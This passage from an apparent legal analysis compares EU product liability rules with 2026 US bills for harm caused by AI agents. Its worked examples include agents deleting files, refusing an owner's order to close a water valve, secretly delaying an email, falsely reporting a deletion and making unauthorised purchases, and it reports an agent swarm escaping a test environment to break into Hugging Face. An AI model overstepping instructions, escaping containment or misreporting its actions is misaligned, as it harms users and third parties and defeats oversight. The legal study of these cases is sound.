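A developer whose chatbot gives dangerous medical advice will cite that case. The claimant can reply that the columnist wrote the advice and the newspaper only printed it, whereas the chatbot's software composed its answer. The Directive's recitals exclude the content of "media files or e-books" but do not mention text that a product generates. Recitals are the numbered explanations before a directive's articles, and courts use them to interpret the articles but cannot apply them as rules. This difficulty does not arise when an AI agent causes harm by acting,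 for example by deleting files or opening a valve.

### Which losses count in Europe

Only people, not companies, can claim under the Directive. They can recover for death or injury, including medically recognised psychological harm, for damage to property, and for the destruction or corruption of data. They cannot recover for the defective product itself or for property they use only for work. Data receive less protection than property because any professional use excludes them. For example, an owner can claim if an agent wrecks a camera used for both wedding jobs and holidays, but not if it corrupts a spreadsheet that tracks both household and business spending.

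The EU's new rules recognise the destruction of data as damage, so if an AI agent deletes a family's photographs, the family can claim the cost of restoring them. This puts European consumers in a better position than Americans, whose courts have yet to decide whether lost files are property. The claim may still be worth little in practice, because a family with a backup has lost nothing, and any payment for the sentimental value of photographs that cannot be restored depends on national law. Covington (2025) notes that claimants can now recover for property damage of any amount, which will help with the small losses that household AI systems are likely to cause.

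The company whose coding agent deleted its customer database cannot recover compensation under the Directive. Nor could Heyneman, because the recitals exclude pure economic loss, along with privacy infringements and discrimination. The Directive forbids contract terms that limit liability, but only the liability it creates, so it does not stop a company from leaving purely financial losses with its customers. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) gives the example of JPMorgan, which leaves losses from its AI agent with the client.

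### One test for every defect

Under Article 7, a product is defective if it lacks the safety "that a person is entitled to expect" or that the law requires. This single test covers all three American kinds of defect. A claimant does not have to choose between arguing that the developer's design was defective and proving that the product departed from it, and does not formally need to prove that an alternative design existed.

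Courts therefore apply the same test to an error, which the developer tried to prevent, and a protective departure, which the developer planned. The court asks whether people are entitled to expect a cutting machine to halt when its user says "stop", or a smart lock to let its owner out even when the street looks dangerous.

National courts may bring back some of the American distinctions. In 2009 Germany's Federal Court of Justice heard a case about airbags that had inflated without a collision. It asked what safety measures were technically possible and reasonable to demand of the manufacturer, and weighed the remaining risks against the airbags' benefits. This is close to the American test for a design defect, so a German claimant would still be wise to bring evidence of a safer design.

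Article 7 lists circumstances that a court must consider when deciding whether a product is defective. One is foreseeable use, which includes some misuse, such as a lapse of concentration or the behaviour of children. A user who has already approved dozens of an agent's prompts and approves the next one without reading it has probably used the agent in a foreseeable way. If a product's "very purpose is to prevent damage", the court must also consider any failure to do so. The recitals give the example of a smoke alarm, but a service that promises to detect a suicidal user might qualify too.

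The most important item for AI systems is the effect of any ability to keep learning or acquire new features after sale. The European Parliament and Council state that if a product's design allows it to develop "unexpected behaviour", the manufacturer is still liable for any resulting harm. This statement appears only in a recital, and the claimant must still show that the product was less safe than people are entitled to expect, so developers are not liable for every harmful surprise. The recital's main effect is probably to defeat the argument that nobody could have known what the system would do. California's ban on blaming the AI still allows that argument in negligence cases.

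Warnings also carry less weight under the EU rules than they might under Geistfeld's version of strict liability. According to the recitals, a warning cannot make an otherwise defective product safe, because the test is what the public at large is entitled to expect. A developer therefore cannot escape liability by warning that its agent sometimes deletes the wrong files.

Under another recital, a court may find a product defective because it belongs to the same series as one already proven defective. In *Benavides*, the American Autopilot case, by contrast, a flaw common to the whole product line could not be a manufacturing defect. The EU legislators had especially dangerous products in mind, such as life-sustaining medical devices. One successful claim over an AI system that controls an insulin pump could therefore make later claims much easier to prove.

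The European test for a defect concerns a product's safety, not its "fitness for use". As in American law, an assistant is therefore not defective if it holds back an angry email that its user told it to send and nobody is harmed.

### Evidence and presumptions

A claimant who presents enough evidence to make a claim plausible can ask the court to order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence. For a harmful departure from user instructions, that would normally include the interaction log and the developer's test results. The court must keep the order proportionate and protect trade secrets, but it can require the defendant to present technical material in a form people can understand.

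Court-ordered disclosure is a bigger change in Europe than it would be in the United States, where parties to a lawsuit can already demand each other's documents. Countries are applying it differently. Covington reports that Denmark's draft lets courts order a company to compile new documents from existing information, while Finland's limits orders to existing evidence and rules out fines for refusing. A Finnish developer would still have a good reason to cooperate, because a court must presume that the product was defective if the defendant fails to disclose the required evidence.

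The claimant normally has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them. Apart from the penalty for not disclosing, four presumptions can help:

- If the product breached a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent this kind of damage, the court presumes a defect. A missing log counts if the law required one.
- If an obvious malfunction caused the damage during foreseeable use, the court presumes a defect. The recitals' example is a glass bottle that explodes.
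- If the claimant has established a defect and the damage is typical of it, the court presumes causation.
- If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult even after disclosure, the claimant needs to show only that the defect, or the causal link, is likely.

The last of these presumptions could matter most for AI. The recitals name machine learning as a source of complexity, and the claimant does not have to explain how the system works. A user whose agent deleted the family photographs could show the instruction, the deletion and a history of similar complaints, and leave the developer to rebut the presumption. National courts will decide how much evidence makes a defect "likely". Reed Smith points out that the Finnish and Swedish drafts use less demanding language than "excessive difficulties", which may conflict with the directive because it generally forbids states to be more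 generous to claimants than its text.

### Defences

A manufacturer can usually avoid liability by proving that the defect probably arose after the product reached the market, but this defence does not cover software that remains under the manufacturer's control. Control includes the ability to supply updates, so the developer of an online AI system will nearly always have it. If an agent follows instructions in January and begins to ignore them after an update in June, the developer is liable as though the defect had been there from the start. The same applies if the defect is the lack of an update needed to keep the product safe.

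The manufacturer can also avoid liability by proving that scientific and technical knowledge was not advanced enough for anyone to discover the defect. Courts judge this by the best knowledge accessible anywhere, including knowledge that became available while the product was under the manufacturer's control. The defence does not cover a known defect that nobody could fix, so a developer that knows its stop command fails once in 100,000 times cannot rely on it. Germany keeps the defence for most products, as do the Dutch and Swedish drafts, while Finland continues to exclude it.

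Under the Directive, a claimant's own carelessness may reduce the award, but a third party's does not. In *Benavides*, Tesla owed only a third of the compensation because the jury assigned two-thirds of the blame to the driver. If the same crash happened under the Directive and the victims proved a defect, Tesla would owe them the full amount and would have to seek a contribution from the driver.

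### A refusal to shut off the water

Suppose a company sells a home assistant that controls the main water valve and runs on a model from a larger AI developer. A user in Berlin buys one in February 2027. In April, while the user is out, a neighbour calls to report the sound of running water. The user tells the assistant to close the valve. It refuses, because the company's rules require someone to confirm the order at a panel on the wall, as a precaution against hackers. By the time the user gets home four hours later, the flat is flooded. (The case and its figures are invented.)

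| Loss | Amount | Recoverable under the Directive? |
|---|---|---|
| Wooden floor | €6,000 | Yes, as damage to property |
| Restoring family photographs from a soaked drive | €400 | Yes, as loss of private data |
| Three nights in a hotel | €450 | Yes, as a result of the damage |
| Laptop used only for work | €1,200 | No |
| The assistant's own wall panel | €200 | No, as part of the defective product |

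The user can claim €6,850 of the €8,250. The assistant is plainly a product, so the dispute will be about whether it was defective. The company will say that the refusal was deliberate, open and meant to protect its customers. The user will say that anyone who buys a remote-controlled valve is entitled to expect it to close in an emergency, and that a code sent to the owner's phone would have kept hackers out just as well. A better product does not by itself prove a defect, but a court can consider what it shows about reasonable expectations. The user should probably win, and more easily if the company advertised the assistant as protection against leaks.

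The user can prove most of the case with the company's rules and the log, and a plumber can testify that the floor would have survived if the valve had closed at once. The presumptions would matter more if the refusal had been an error, such as if the model had misclassified "close the valve" as a joke. Perhaps nobody could explain why that happened, but the user could argue that it was an obvious malfunction. So the kind of departure affects how a claimant proves a defect, even though the legal test is the same.

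None of the main defences applies to the company. It wrote the rule, so it cannot argue that nobody could have discovered it. Adding the rule in a March update would not give it a defence either. It would have one if a law had required the rule. The developer of the underlying model can avoid liability by proving that the defect lay in the company's design or instructions. If the neighbour had a key and the user never thought to ask for help, a court might reduce the award by a fifth, to €5,480.

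The analysis would be the same if the assistant had refused for the user's own good, perhaps to protect the boiler. That purpose would be one of the circumstances, but the Directive gives it no special weight.

### Fault claims after the withdrawn directive

The Commission had planned a second directive for claims that depend on fault. It proposed this AI Liability Directive in 2022 and withdrew it in 2025 as part of a drive to simplify EU law, according to *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026). The proposal would have let courts order disclosure about high-risk AI systems. Under certain conditions, courts would also have presumed that a defendant's fault caused what an AI system did or failed to do.

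Its loss affects people and companies that the product rules leave out. Suppose an AI agent breaks into a European gym's booking system and the gym spends €30,000 on repairs. As a company, the gym cannot use the product rules. It must show under national law that the user or developer was at fault and that the fault led to the break-in, and in many countries it will have little access to the logs.

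The withdrawn directive would have helped the gym only a little. A booking agent would probably not have counted as high-risk, so the disclosure rule would not have applied. The gym might have benefited from the presumption about causation, but it would still have had to prove fault. The proposal also would not have changed national rules on financial loss. Outside contract, German law generally does not compensate pure economic loss caused by carelessness, but French law can.

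In October 2026 the European Parliament debated whether to revive the withdrawn proposal. Alex Agius Saliba, a Maltese Socialist, called the withdrawal a big mistake. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, compared AI to a phone charger that explodes in someone's house, for which the manufacturer has to pay. The comparison fits the product rules better than the withdrawn proposal, since a manufacturer already pays for an exploding charger without proof of fault. Van Sparrentak also demanded that a new law cover testing and development. This addresses a gap in the product rules, under which a manufacturer is not liable for a product it never placed on the market or put into service. The experimental model that breached the Australian Medicare portal had not been placed on the market or put into service.

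Arba Kokalari, a Swedish centre-right member, answered that the AI Act already provides a full rulebook. But that Act mainly regulates companies and punishes breaches, and it gives injured people no general right to compensation. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) and Brando Benifei, an Italian Socialist member, discuss the further difficulty of assigning responsibility among the many firms that contribute to an AI system.

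### The AI Act's rule on human oversight

The AI Act may still help a claimant show what people are entitled to expect. Article 14 requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. An overseer must be able to disregard or reverse the system's output and to halt the system safely with a stop button or similar procedure.

Article 14 was due to apply to most high-risk systems from 2 August 2026, but a package of amendments, which Stanciuc calls the AI omnibus, had delayed a core part of the Act that includes the rules for these systems. Under the Commission's proposal for the package, the rules would apply by December 2027 at the latest for stand-alone systems and by August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own safety laws. EUbusiness' *EU starts to enforce AI Act rules and transparency requirements* (2026) reports that authorities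 began enforcing other parts of the Act on 2 August 2026, including its transparency rules.

Once Article 14 applies, a high-risk system that keeps running after someone presses its stop button will lack the safety that the law requires, and a court will presume a defect if the failure causes the kind of harm the rule is meant to prevent. Until then, a claimant can cite Article 14 only as evidence of reasonable expectations. For the workshop cutting machine, a claimant can already rely on EU machinery law, which requires most machines to have an emergency stop.

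Most home assistants and office agents are not high-risk under the Act, so Article 14 does not bind them directly. A claimant could still argue that people expect to be able to stop any AI system that acts on its own. The developer would reply that legislators considered the question and chose to require this only of high-risk systems. For an agent that can empty a bank account or flood a flat, the claimant's argument seems stronger, because under Article 7 of the Directive a product can be defective if it lacks the safety people are entitled to expect, even if it meets existing legal requirements.

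### When a surprise purchase binds the consumer

The product liability rules do not cover a digital assistant that buys the wrong thing. The European Law Institute, a private body much like the American Law Institute, has written model rules on such purchases. Its fellows adopted them on 15 April 2025, according to the institute's *ELI Publishes Guiding Principles and Model Rules on Digital Assistants* (2025). Among other things, the model rules cover when an assistant's unexpected act binds the consumer, but they are only recommendations to legislators.

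The European Law Institute treats the assistant as the consumer's tool, not as an agent. On a strict view of tools, every purchase the assistant makes would count as the consumer's own. But in the Institute's *ELI DACC Model Rules Webinar II*, a discussant named Tang doubted that the approach differs from agency theory, because the rules have agent-like features. Tang also worried about fairness to traders when assistants behave unpredictably, a concern that would hardly arise if the consumer always had to pay.

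In a presentation, Rodriguez de las Heras (2025), one of the rules' four lead authors, lists earlier principles on automated decisions. The principles attribute a decision to the system's operator and make the operator bear the risks. That approach suits an airline with a chatbot, but it would be harsh on consumers if they counted as the operators of assistants whose workings they cannot inspect.

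A United Nations model law on automated contracting, adopted in 2024, offers a possible compromise. The other party cannot rely on an automated system's act if the person using the system could not reasonably have expected it and the other party knew or should have known this. Suppose a user asks an assistant to reorder coffee and it buys a €900 espresso machine. The user is bound because the shop has no reason to suspect a mistake. If the assistant orders 400 machines for delivery to a one-bedroom flat, the shop should realise that something has gone wrong, so it cannot hold the user to the order. Dropping the second condition would protect the user in both cases, but an innocent shop would then bear the cost of the assistant's mistake.

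For many online purchases, EU consumer law already provides a simpler remedy, the right to withdraw within 14 days without giving a reason. The user can return the espresso machine, usually at their own expense. The right does not cover hotel rooms or concert tickets for particular dates, so the question of authority will matter most for bookings. Heyneman could not have used it for the Davos sponsorship either, because he was acting for his business.

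## American bills and model laws: product rules against agent rules

European legislators have decided that software is a product. American legislators have only made proposals, which differ on who should pay when an AI system does something nobody told it to do. Several would let injured people sue the developer under product law, and one would give AI agents duties like those of a human agent. Two drafts from October 2026 mainly concern harm to strangers.

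None of these proposals appears to have become law by early December 2026. Any federal bill that has not passed when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors would have to reintroduce it.

### The Hugging Face intrusion

On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets, announced that a swarm of AI agents had broken into part of its systems. Five days later OpenAI said the agents were its own. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), they had escaped a supposedly isolated test environment. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, later reported that more than 1,200 agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 of them had carried out the attack.

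OpenAI both developed and ran the agents, so no customer could share the blame. A rule written with this event in mind can leave out the hardest part of a case like Heyneman's, which is dividing the loss between a company and the user who gave the instruction.

### Four ways to sue a developer

The most detailed product text is the U.S. Senate's *AI LEAD Act* (S. 2937). Dick Durbin, an Illinois Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, introduced it in September 2025, and the Senate does not appear to have voted on it. It treats AI systems as products and would let claimants sue a developer in federal court on any of four grounds:

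- The developer failed to take reasonable care over the design.
- The developer failed to take reasonable care over instructions or warnings.
- The system did not conform to an express warranty.
- The system was in a "defective condition unreasonably dangerous" when someone used or misused it in a foreseeable way.

The wording about unreasonable danger comes from section 402A, and a developer would be liable on that ground even if it had taken all possible care.

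The bill's definition of harm includes "financial or reputational injury", which would remove the obstacle that probably defeats Heyneman's claim under present law. He could argue that a careful designer would have made the agent ask before accepting a contract. He would still have to show that the missing approval step left the product "not reasonably safe", and that phrase is an awkward fit for software that bought a sponsorship. If Shortwave had advertised that its agent always asks before spending money, the warranty ground would suit him better because he would not have to show that the product was dangerous.

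The bill would also stop developers from using their terms of service to waive users' rights or unreasonably limit liability. For example, a freelance designer's agent might buy $6,000 of advertising despite a promise never to spend more than $500 without asking. If the contract limited the designer's claim to a refund, a court could disregard that limit as unreasonable and award the $6,000.

A company whose coding agent deleted its database might have no claim under the bill. The bill gives the right to sue to the federal and state attorneys general, to "an individual" and to classes of individuals. Its definition of "person" lists individuals and corporations separately, so a corporation is presumably not an individual. Yet the heading of the main liability section refers to harm to a "business or consumer". The mismatch looks like a drafting mistake, but a judge might still apply the text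 as written.

### Unexpected behaviour as part of the design

Under the bill, a system's design includes the choice of training data, the training itself, and "unexpected skills or behaviors" that appear in the product. A developer would therefore struggle to defend itself by arguing that nobody designed the behaviour. Herbosch would classify bad training data as a manufacturing defect, whereas the bill treats it as part of the design.

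This classification has a drawback for claimants, because the bill adopts the 1998 Restatement's requirement of a reasonable alternative design, except where a design is "manifestly unreasonable". The bill also adopts the malfunction doctrine.

It is unclear whether the alternative-design requirement applies to the strict liability ground, and much of what the bill would change for errors depends on the answer. The requirement cites the careless-design ground by number, but it describes a claim that the product is "unreasonably dangerous", which is the language of the strict ground. If it covers only careless design, claimants could avoid it by pleading strict liability, and few would try to prove carelessness. If it covers both, a user injured when the workshop machine ignored a stop command would still have to show what a better design would have done.

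The bill has no exception for departures meant to help the user. It counts any "distortion of a person's behavior" that a reasonable person would find highly offensive as harm. That might cover an assistant that manipulates its user into keeping a subscription, but probably not one that delays an email, since the delay does not change what the user does.

### When the user stands in for the developer

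The bill's rules on deployers could be harsh on ordinary users. Its definition of a deployer includes anyone who uses an AI system for personal purposes, so Heyneman would be one. This would usually do him no harm, because a deployer is liable as a developer only after substantially modifying the system or intentionally misusing it, and a court must dismiss an otherwise blameless deployer if the developer is before the court and able to pay.

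If the developer is insolvent or outside the court's jurisdiction, however, the deployer may be liable to the same extent as the developer. Suppose the AI agent that drifted from selling furniture into trading a neighbour's shares ran on a foreign model that the user had downloaded. If the court has no jurisdiction over the developer, the user might owe the neighbour the whole $15,000. The bill lets the user claim the money back from the developer, but the user is unlikely to recover it for the same reason.

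The rule makes more sense for businesses, which can choose a supplier able to pay. Judges might well decline to apply it to a consumer, since the bill provides only that the deployer "may" be liable, but limiting the rule to commercial deployers would be safer.

### A general duty of care

In March 2026 Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican then running for governor, released the Trump America AI Act as a discussion draft, which invites comments before a bill is formally introduced. According to Roll Call's *AI draft bill would revamp online landscape* (2026), the nearly 300-page draft would impose a duty of care on AI developers and phase out legal protections for hosts of user-generated content.

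A duty of care is a negligence rule, so it helps claimants most where the developer made an identifiable choice, such as leaving out an approval step before large purchases. But the developer of the workshop machine has probably met its duty if it tested the machine well and knew no way to make missed stop commands rarer. The injured user would then need another ground for a claim.

### Two model laws for the states

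The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce extreme risks from AI, published two model bills for state legislatures in July 2026. No state appears to have adopted either. Tsalidis's *Frontier AI Product Liability Act* would classify the most capable general-purpose models as products and their developers as manufacturers.

Under the model bill, a developer could not defend itself by arguing that an AI model acted autonomously, "unexpectedly or contrary to its design". This goes further than California's ban on blaming the AI, which lets developers argue that nobody could have foreseen the harm. Foreseeability would still matter under the bill because it keeps the existing defect tests, several of which depend on which risks were foreseeable.

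The model bill comes closest of the proposals to treating disobedience as a defect. A court would have to consider whether a person had a genuine capacity to "understand, direct, and countermand" the model's operations and so prevent the harm. A control that exists but is impractical to use would not by itself protect the developer. A user who clicked through forty approval prompts in a morning could argue that the prompts gave them no real control. If the model secretly departed from instructions to prevent harm, that would also count against the developer, because users cannot countermand what they do not know about. But disobedience would be only one consideration, and refusals that prevent misuse would count in the developer's favour.

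The model bill would also make evidence easier to get. Developers would have to keep logs, test results and incident reports for at least six years, and a court could draw an unfavourable conclusion if relevant records were missing. These rules would help someone whose agent reported a deletion that never happened.

The bill does not change which losses a state's product law covers, so Heyneman's purely financial loss would probably remain uncovered. Users might also face new liability, because a deployer again includes someone who uses a model for personal purposes, and developers, distributors and deployers are jointly liable to the extent that each was a proximate (legally sufficient) cause of the harm. A court should rarely find that an ordinary instruction was a proximate cause of a break-in, but the bill does not rule it out.

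The second model bill, Tsalidis's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act*, would make frontier developers pay for catastrophic harm without proof of a defect or negligence. It exempts independent deployers and users from liability under the Act. Harm is catastrophic if it involves at least 100 deaths, substantial injury or illness in at least 500 people, more than $1 billion of property damage over twelve months, or significant disruption of critical infrastructure.

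A single disobeyed instruction will rarely cause that much harm. Harm to infrastructure is the most likely exception, because the bill sets no minimum loss for it. If a water company told an agent to cut its electricity costs and the agent shut down the pumps, the developer could be liable even if nobody could say what was wrong with the model.

Deaths also add up across all of one developer's models over twelve months. If claimants proved that a company's chatbots had caused 100 suicides in a year, the families could recover without identifying a safer design, but with 99 they would have to rely on existing law. Any threshold creates a gap like this, but this one would give both sides a strong reason to dispute causation in every case.

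### Loyalty when the user is wrong

Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, released a discussion draft of the *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (2026) on 29 June and introduced it as S. 5051 on 21 July. The bill went to the Senate Commerce Committee. It is mainly about competition and would require platforms with more than 50 million American customers to let users appoint an AI agent to shop, manage accounts or communicate for them.

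In return for this access, AI agents would have duties resembling those of a fiduciary, someone, such as a trustee, who must put another person's interests first. CBS News' *Consumers need protection from AI agents, lawmaker says* (2026) quotes Warner as saying that AI agents "must be accountable to the people they serve". Under the June draft, an agent may not manage a user's affairs on a platform in a way that benefits the agent at the user's expense, will cause the user reasonably foreseeable harm, or is inconsistent with the user's "directions or reasonable expectations". It must also act with the care of an ordinarily prudent person.

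The draft does not explain what an agent should do when following a direction would harm the user. Suppose a user orders a non-refundable $3,000 holiday for a week in which their calendar shows an operation. Booking it may cause foreseeable harm, but booking a refundable one instead would depart from the direction. Because both duties limit what the agent does on the platform, the agent can satisfy them by pausing and explaining the problem. On this reading, loyalty sometimes allows the agent to refuse, but not to replace the user's choice with its own. An assistant that secretly held an email until morning would break the duty to follow directions, even if the delay was meant to help the user.

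The case is harder if the user replies, "I know about the operation. Book it anyway." Under the June draft, no "form of user consent" can waive the duties. Read literally, the draft still requires the agent to refuse if it foresees harm, whereas ordinary agency law would let the user insist. Most users could book the holiday themselves, but a blind user who relies on the agent to navigate the site might find that difficult.

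A better reading is that the draft does not forbid harm the user has knowingly accepted. Otherwise an agent could hardly buy cigarettes for a smoker. Under this reading, the ban on waivers would still stop providers from hiding permission for self-dealing in their terms, which is its most useful function. If Congress wants this result, it should put it in the text.

*Designing Loyalty*, a policy brief from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, suggests a useful limit. Developers and deployers would have to act in users' best interests "within the scope of the delegated task". An agent told to book a flight should not recommend an airline to earn a commission, but this standard gives it little authority to manage the traveller's health. Tech Policy Press' *Senator Warner Makes a First Foray into Agentic AI Regulation* notes a practical difficulty. An agent must understand a particular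 consumer's interests before it can serve them, and one without access to the user's calendar, for example, cannot know about a scheduled operation.

### A loyalty duty without compensation

Warner's June draft gives users no right of their own to sue for compensation when an agent breaks its duties. The Federal Trade Commission, the main federal consumer protection agency, would enforce those duties. It could remove a provider from its register and, in setting a fine, would treat each affected user as a separate violation.

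A single overstep like the Davos sponsorship might not lead to a penalty either. A provider must take reasonable measures to keep its agents within their duties, but an agent's own violations count against the provider only when they form a "pattern or practice", which one event would not. The draft would still help a user prove what happened, because it requires an agent to keep real-time records of its actions and show them to the user on request.

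Davis Wright Tremaine notes that the bill does not settle when an AI agent can bind its user to a contract or who bears the loss from an unauthorised act. In the firm's example, a user asks for "a good hotel in New York" and the agent books one that is much more expensive than the user expected. Under the June draft, a group of federal agencies would develop proposals to prevent harm to businesses and the government from agents' fraud, misuse or "genuine mistake". The proposals would not cover harm to consumers, even though the bill is meant to protect them.

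### Liability for hacking by an AI agent

At a Senate hearing on 30 September, Hawley argued that the makers of AI agents should be responsible when the agents crash a hospital's emergency room or shut down a bank. He was discussing the agents' conduct but described them as "a product", according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026). He had announced a plan to make companies liable for reckless design and users for reckless deployment.

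The next day he and Chris Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat, presented the AI Agent Accountability Act. It is slightly unclear whether they have formally introduced it. Hawley's press release, carried by Targeted News Service, calls the bill "announced", but *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026) reports that the senators have introduced it.

The bill would amend the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the federal hacking law at issue in *Amazon v. Perplexity*. *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026), a Taiwanese news report, describes different conditions for operator and developer liability. An operator would be liable if it knew that its agent would recklessly cause damage or loss by hacking. A developer would be liable if it knew or should have known that its agent could hack and it failed to take reasonable precautions. Both would face criminal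 and civil liability, and state attorneys general could also bring cases.

As reported, the standard for holding a developer liable is closer to negligence than to the reckless design Hawley had described two days earlier. Since the Hugging Face intrusion, a leading developer could hardly deny knowing that its agents might be able to hack, so most cases would depend on whether its precautions were reasonable.

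The bill would help the gym whose booking system an AI agent allegedly hacked, since the present Act probably reaches neither the user nor the developer. Under the bill, the user would be liable only if they knew the agent would behave this way, but the developer might have to pay. The gym could recover even if its loss were purely financial, since the Act already lets victims claim the cost of responding to an intrusion in many cases. The bill would not help a user whose agent bought an unwanted sponsorship, because the purchase involved no hacking.

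Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told the hearing that hacking laws may be hard to apply to AI because they require proof of intent, a standard written for humans. He encouraged Congress to adopt strict liability for AI developers. Under that rule, the gym would not have to show that the developer failed to take reasonable precautions, but it would still have to prove that the developer's agent caused the intrusion. Murphy instead said that executives might face prison, according to 葉. Because prison is a severe penalty for failing to take reasonable precautions, a court would probably want clear statutory language before imposing it.

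On 7 October Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat in the House, released a draft bill, the CLAIM Act. *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026) reports that the draft is meant to clarify developers' liability when their agents cause harm and to make it easier for third parties to sue. A third party such as the gym has usually not accepted the developer's terms of service, so the developer cannot rely on a liability limit in them. The draft seems unlikely to help Heyneman, who as the user has accepted the terms and is not a third party.

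How much the law would help the gym depends on what a claimant must prove. If the law only confirmed that developers owe strangers reasonable care, the gym would still have to show what the developer did wrong. If it treated an agent's acts like those of an employee, proving the break-in might be enough.

### The case against new liability

In June 2025 Senator Cynthia Lummis, a Wyoming Republican, took the opposite approach by introducing the Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise (RISE) Act. It would protect developers from civil suits over errors their systems make when professionals, such as doctors and lawyers, use them to serve clients. To qualify, a developer would have to publish information about the model and the specification that governs its behaviour, and tell professionals about known failures. The protection would not cover recklessness or deliberate misconduct.

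The argument for the RISE Act is strongest when a professional can check the result, as when a lawyer reads an AI-drafted contract before the client signs it. The argument is weaker when a system acts before anyone can check. If a lawyer writes, "Do not file this until I approve it," and the system files it anyway, the lawyer's expertise could not have prevented the mistake. The Act could still help some claimants indirectly. To qualify for its protection, a developer would have to publish the system's intended design, and a claimant whose case fell outside that protection could use the published design as evidence that the system had departed from it.

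The White House prefers voluntary commitments to new regulation. On 29 September President Trump met AI executives, who signed a document stating that every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely. Roll Call reports that Trump called it "morally binding". A moral commitment gives an injured person no new right to compensation, so this policy leaves lawsuits under existing law as the main way to make a company pay. Ohm is fairly comfortable with part of that approach because he thinks the common law is flexible enough to apply old principles to new situations, but he also wants Congress to go further.

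Other opponents worry about competition. At the same hearing, Republican senators Rick Scott and Joni Ernst stressed the need to keep up with China. Reason's *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI* (2025) argues that the AI LEAD Act and another Hawley bill would set back American AI and the economy. The AI LEAD Act weakens this objection by also covering foreign developers and requiring them to appoint a representative in the United States who can receive lawsuits. But enforcing a judgment against a foreign company with no American assets may be difficult, so domestic firms could still bear more of the cost.

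In an invented example, a company has 50,000 subscribers who each pay $240 a year, and its agent makes an unauthorised purchase for one in 200 of them, at an average loss of $4,000. Compensating all 250 would cost $1 million, or $20 per subscriber. Without compensation, those 250 people bear the same loss, so most of the $1 million is not a new cost to society. Spreading the loss through the subscription price seems fairer and gives the company a reason to add an approval step.

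The example omits legal fees and the possibility that users will take less care when someone else pays. It also assumes that failures happen independently. If a faulty update cost every subscriber $4,000, the company would owe $200 million, more than sixteen years of its revenue. This risk is a serious objection to unlimited strict liability for financial loss, especially for small companies, but a much weaker objection to making a company pay when it carelessly left out an approval step or broke a specific promise.

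### What the next Congress may do

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026 and take control in January 2027. In *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (November 2026), the law firm WilmerHale expects AI to top the new Congress's agenda, with hearings and subpoenas. Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (November 2026) says strong legislation is much more likely than before but would still need President Trump's signature. Overriding a veto would take a two-thirds vote in each house.

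Democrats seem to agree more about the need for binding rules than about who should pay for harm. At the September hearing, they focused on mandatory safety standards and reviews. Senator Andy Kim of New Jersey said there was growing recognition that voluntary commitments would not be enough. On the day Trahan released her draft, the top Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee unveiled a framework for "catastrophic" AI risks, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*. Safety rules might prevent another Hugging Face intrusion, but they would not by themselves compensate a user whose agent overspent.

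A liability bill may have a better chance than the party division suggests, because Hawley has worked with Democrats on several proposals. The AI LEAD Act will need a new Democratic sponsor, since Durbin did not seek re-election. The change of sponsor would be a good time to clarify whether companies can sue and to remove the rule that could make an ordinary user pay in place of an absent developer.

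### Two departures under each proposal

The table shows what each proposal would add to existing law in two cases. The overstep is the break-in at the gym, which led to $30,000 of repairs. The protective departure is an assistant secretly holding an email until morning, which costs the user a $40,000 contract.

| Proposal | Status, December 2026 | Overstep: who pays the gym? | Protective departure: who pays the user? |
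|---|---|---|---|
| AI LEAD Act | Senate bill | The developer, if the gym proves one of the four grounds, but a company may have no right to sue | The developer, if an individual user proves a careless design or a broken promise |
| Blackburn draft | Discussion draft | The developer, if it was careless and the duty covers this loss | The same |
| Frontier AI Product Liability Act | Model state bill | The developer, if the model was defective and state law covers the loss; possibly the user too | Probably nobody, because the loss is purely financial |
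| AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act | Model state bill | Nobody, because the harm is too small | Nobody, because the harm is too small |
| AI AGENT Act | Senate bill | Nobody; a gym's booking system is probably too small to be covered | Nobody, although the assistant broke its duty if it was acting on a covered platform |
| AI Agent Accountability Act | Announced; reports differ on whether it is introduced | The developer, if it lacked reasonable precautions; the user only with knowledge that the agent would hack | Nobody, because there was no hacking |
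| CLAIM Act | Draft | Possibly the developer, depending on what the gym must prove | Probably nobody, because the user is not a third party |
| RISE Act | Senate bill | No change, because the user was not serving a client | No change for most users; a professional serving a client might lose the right to sue the developer |
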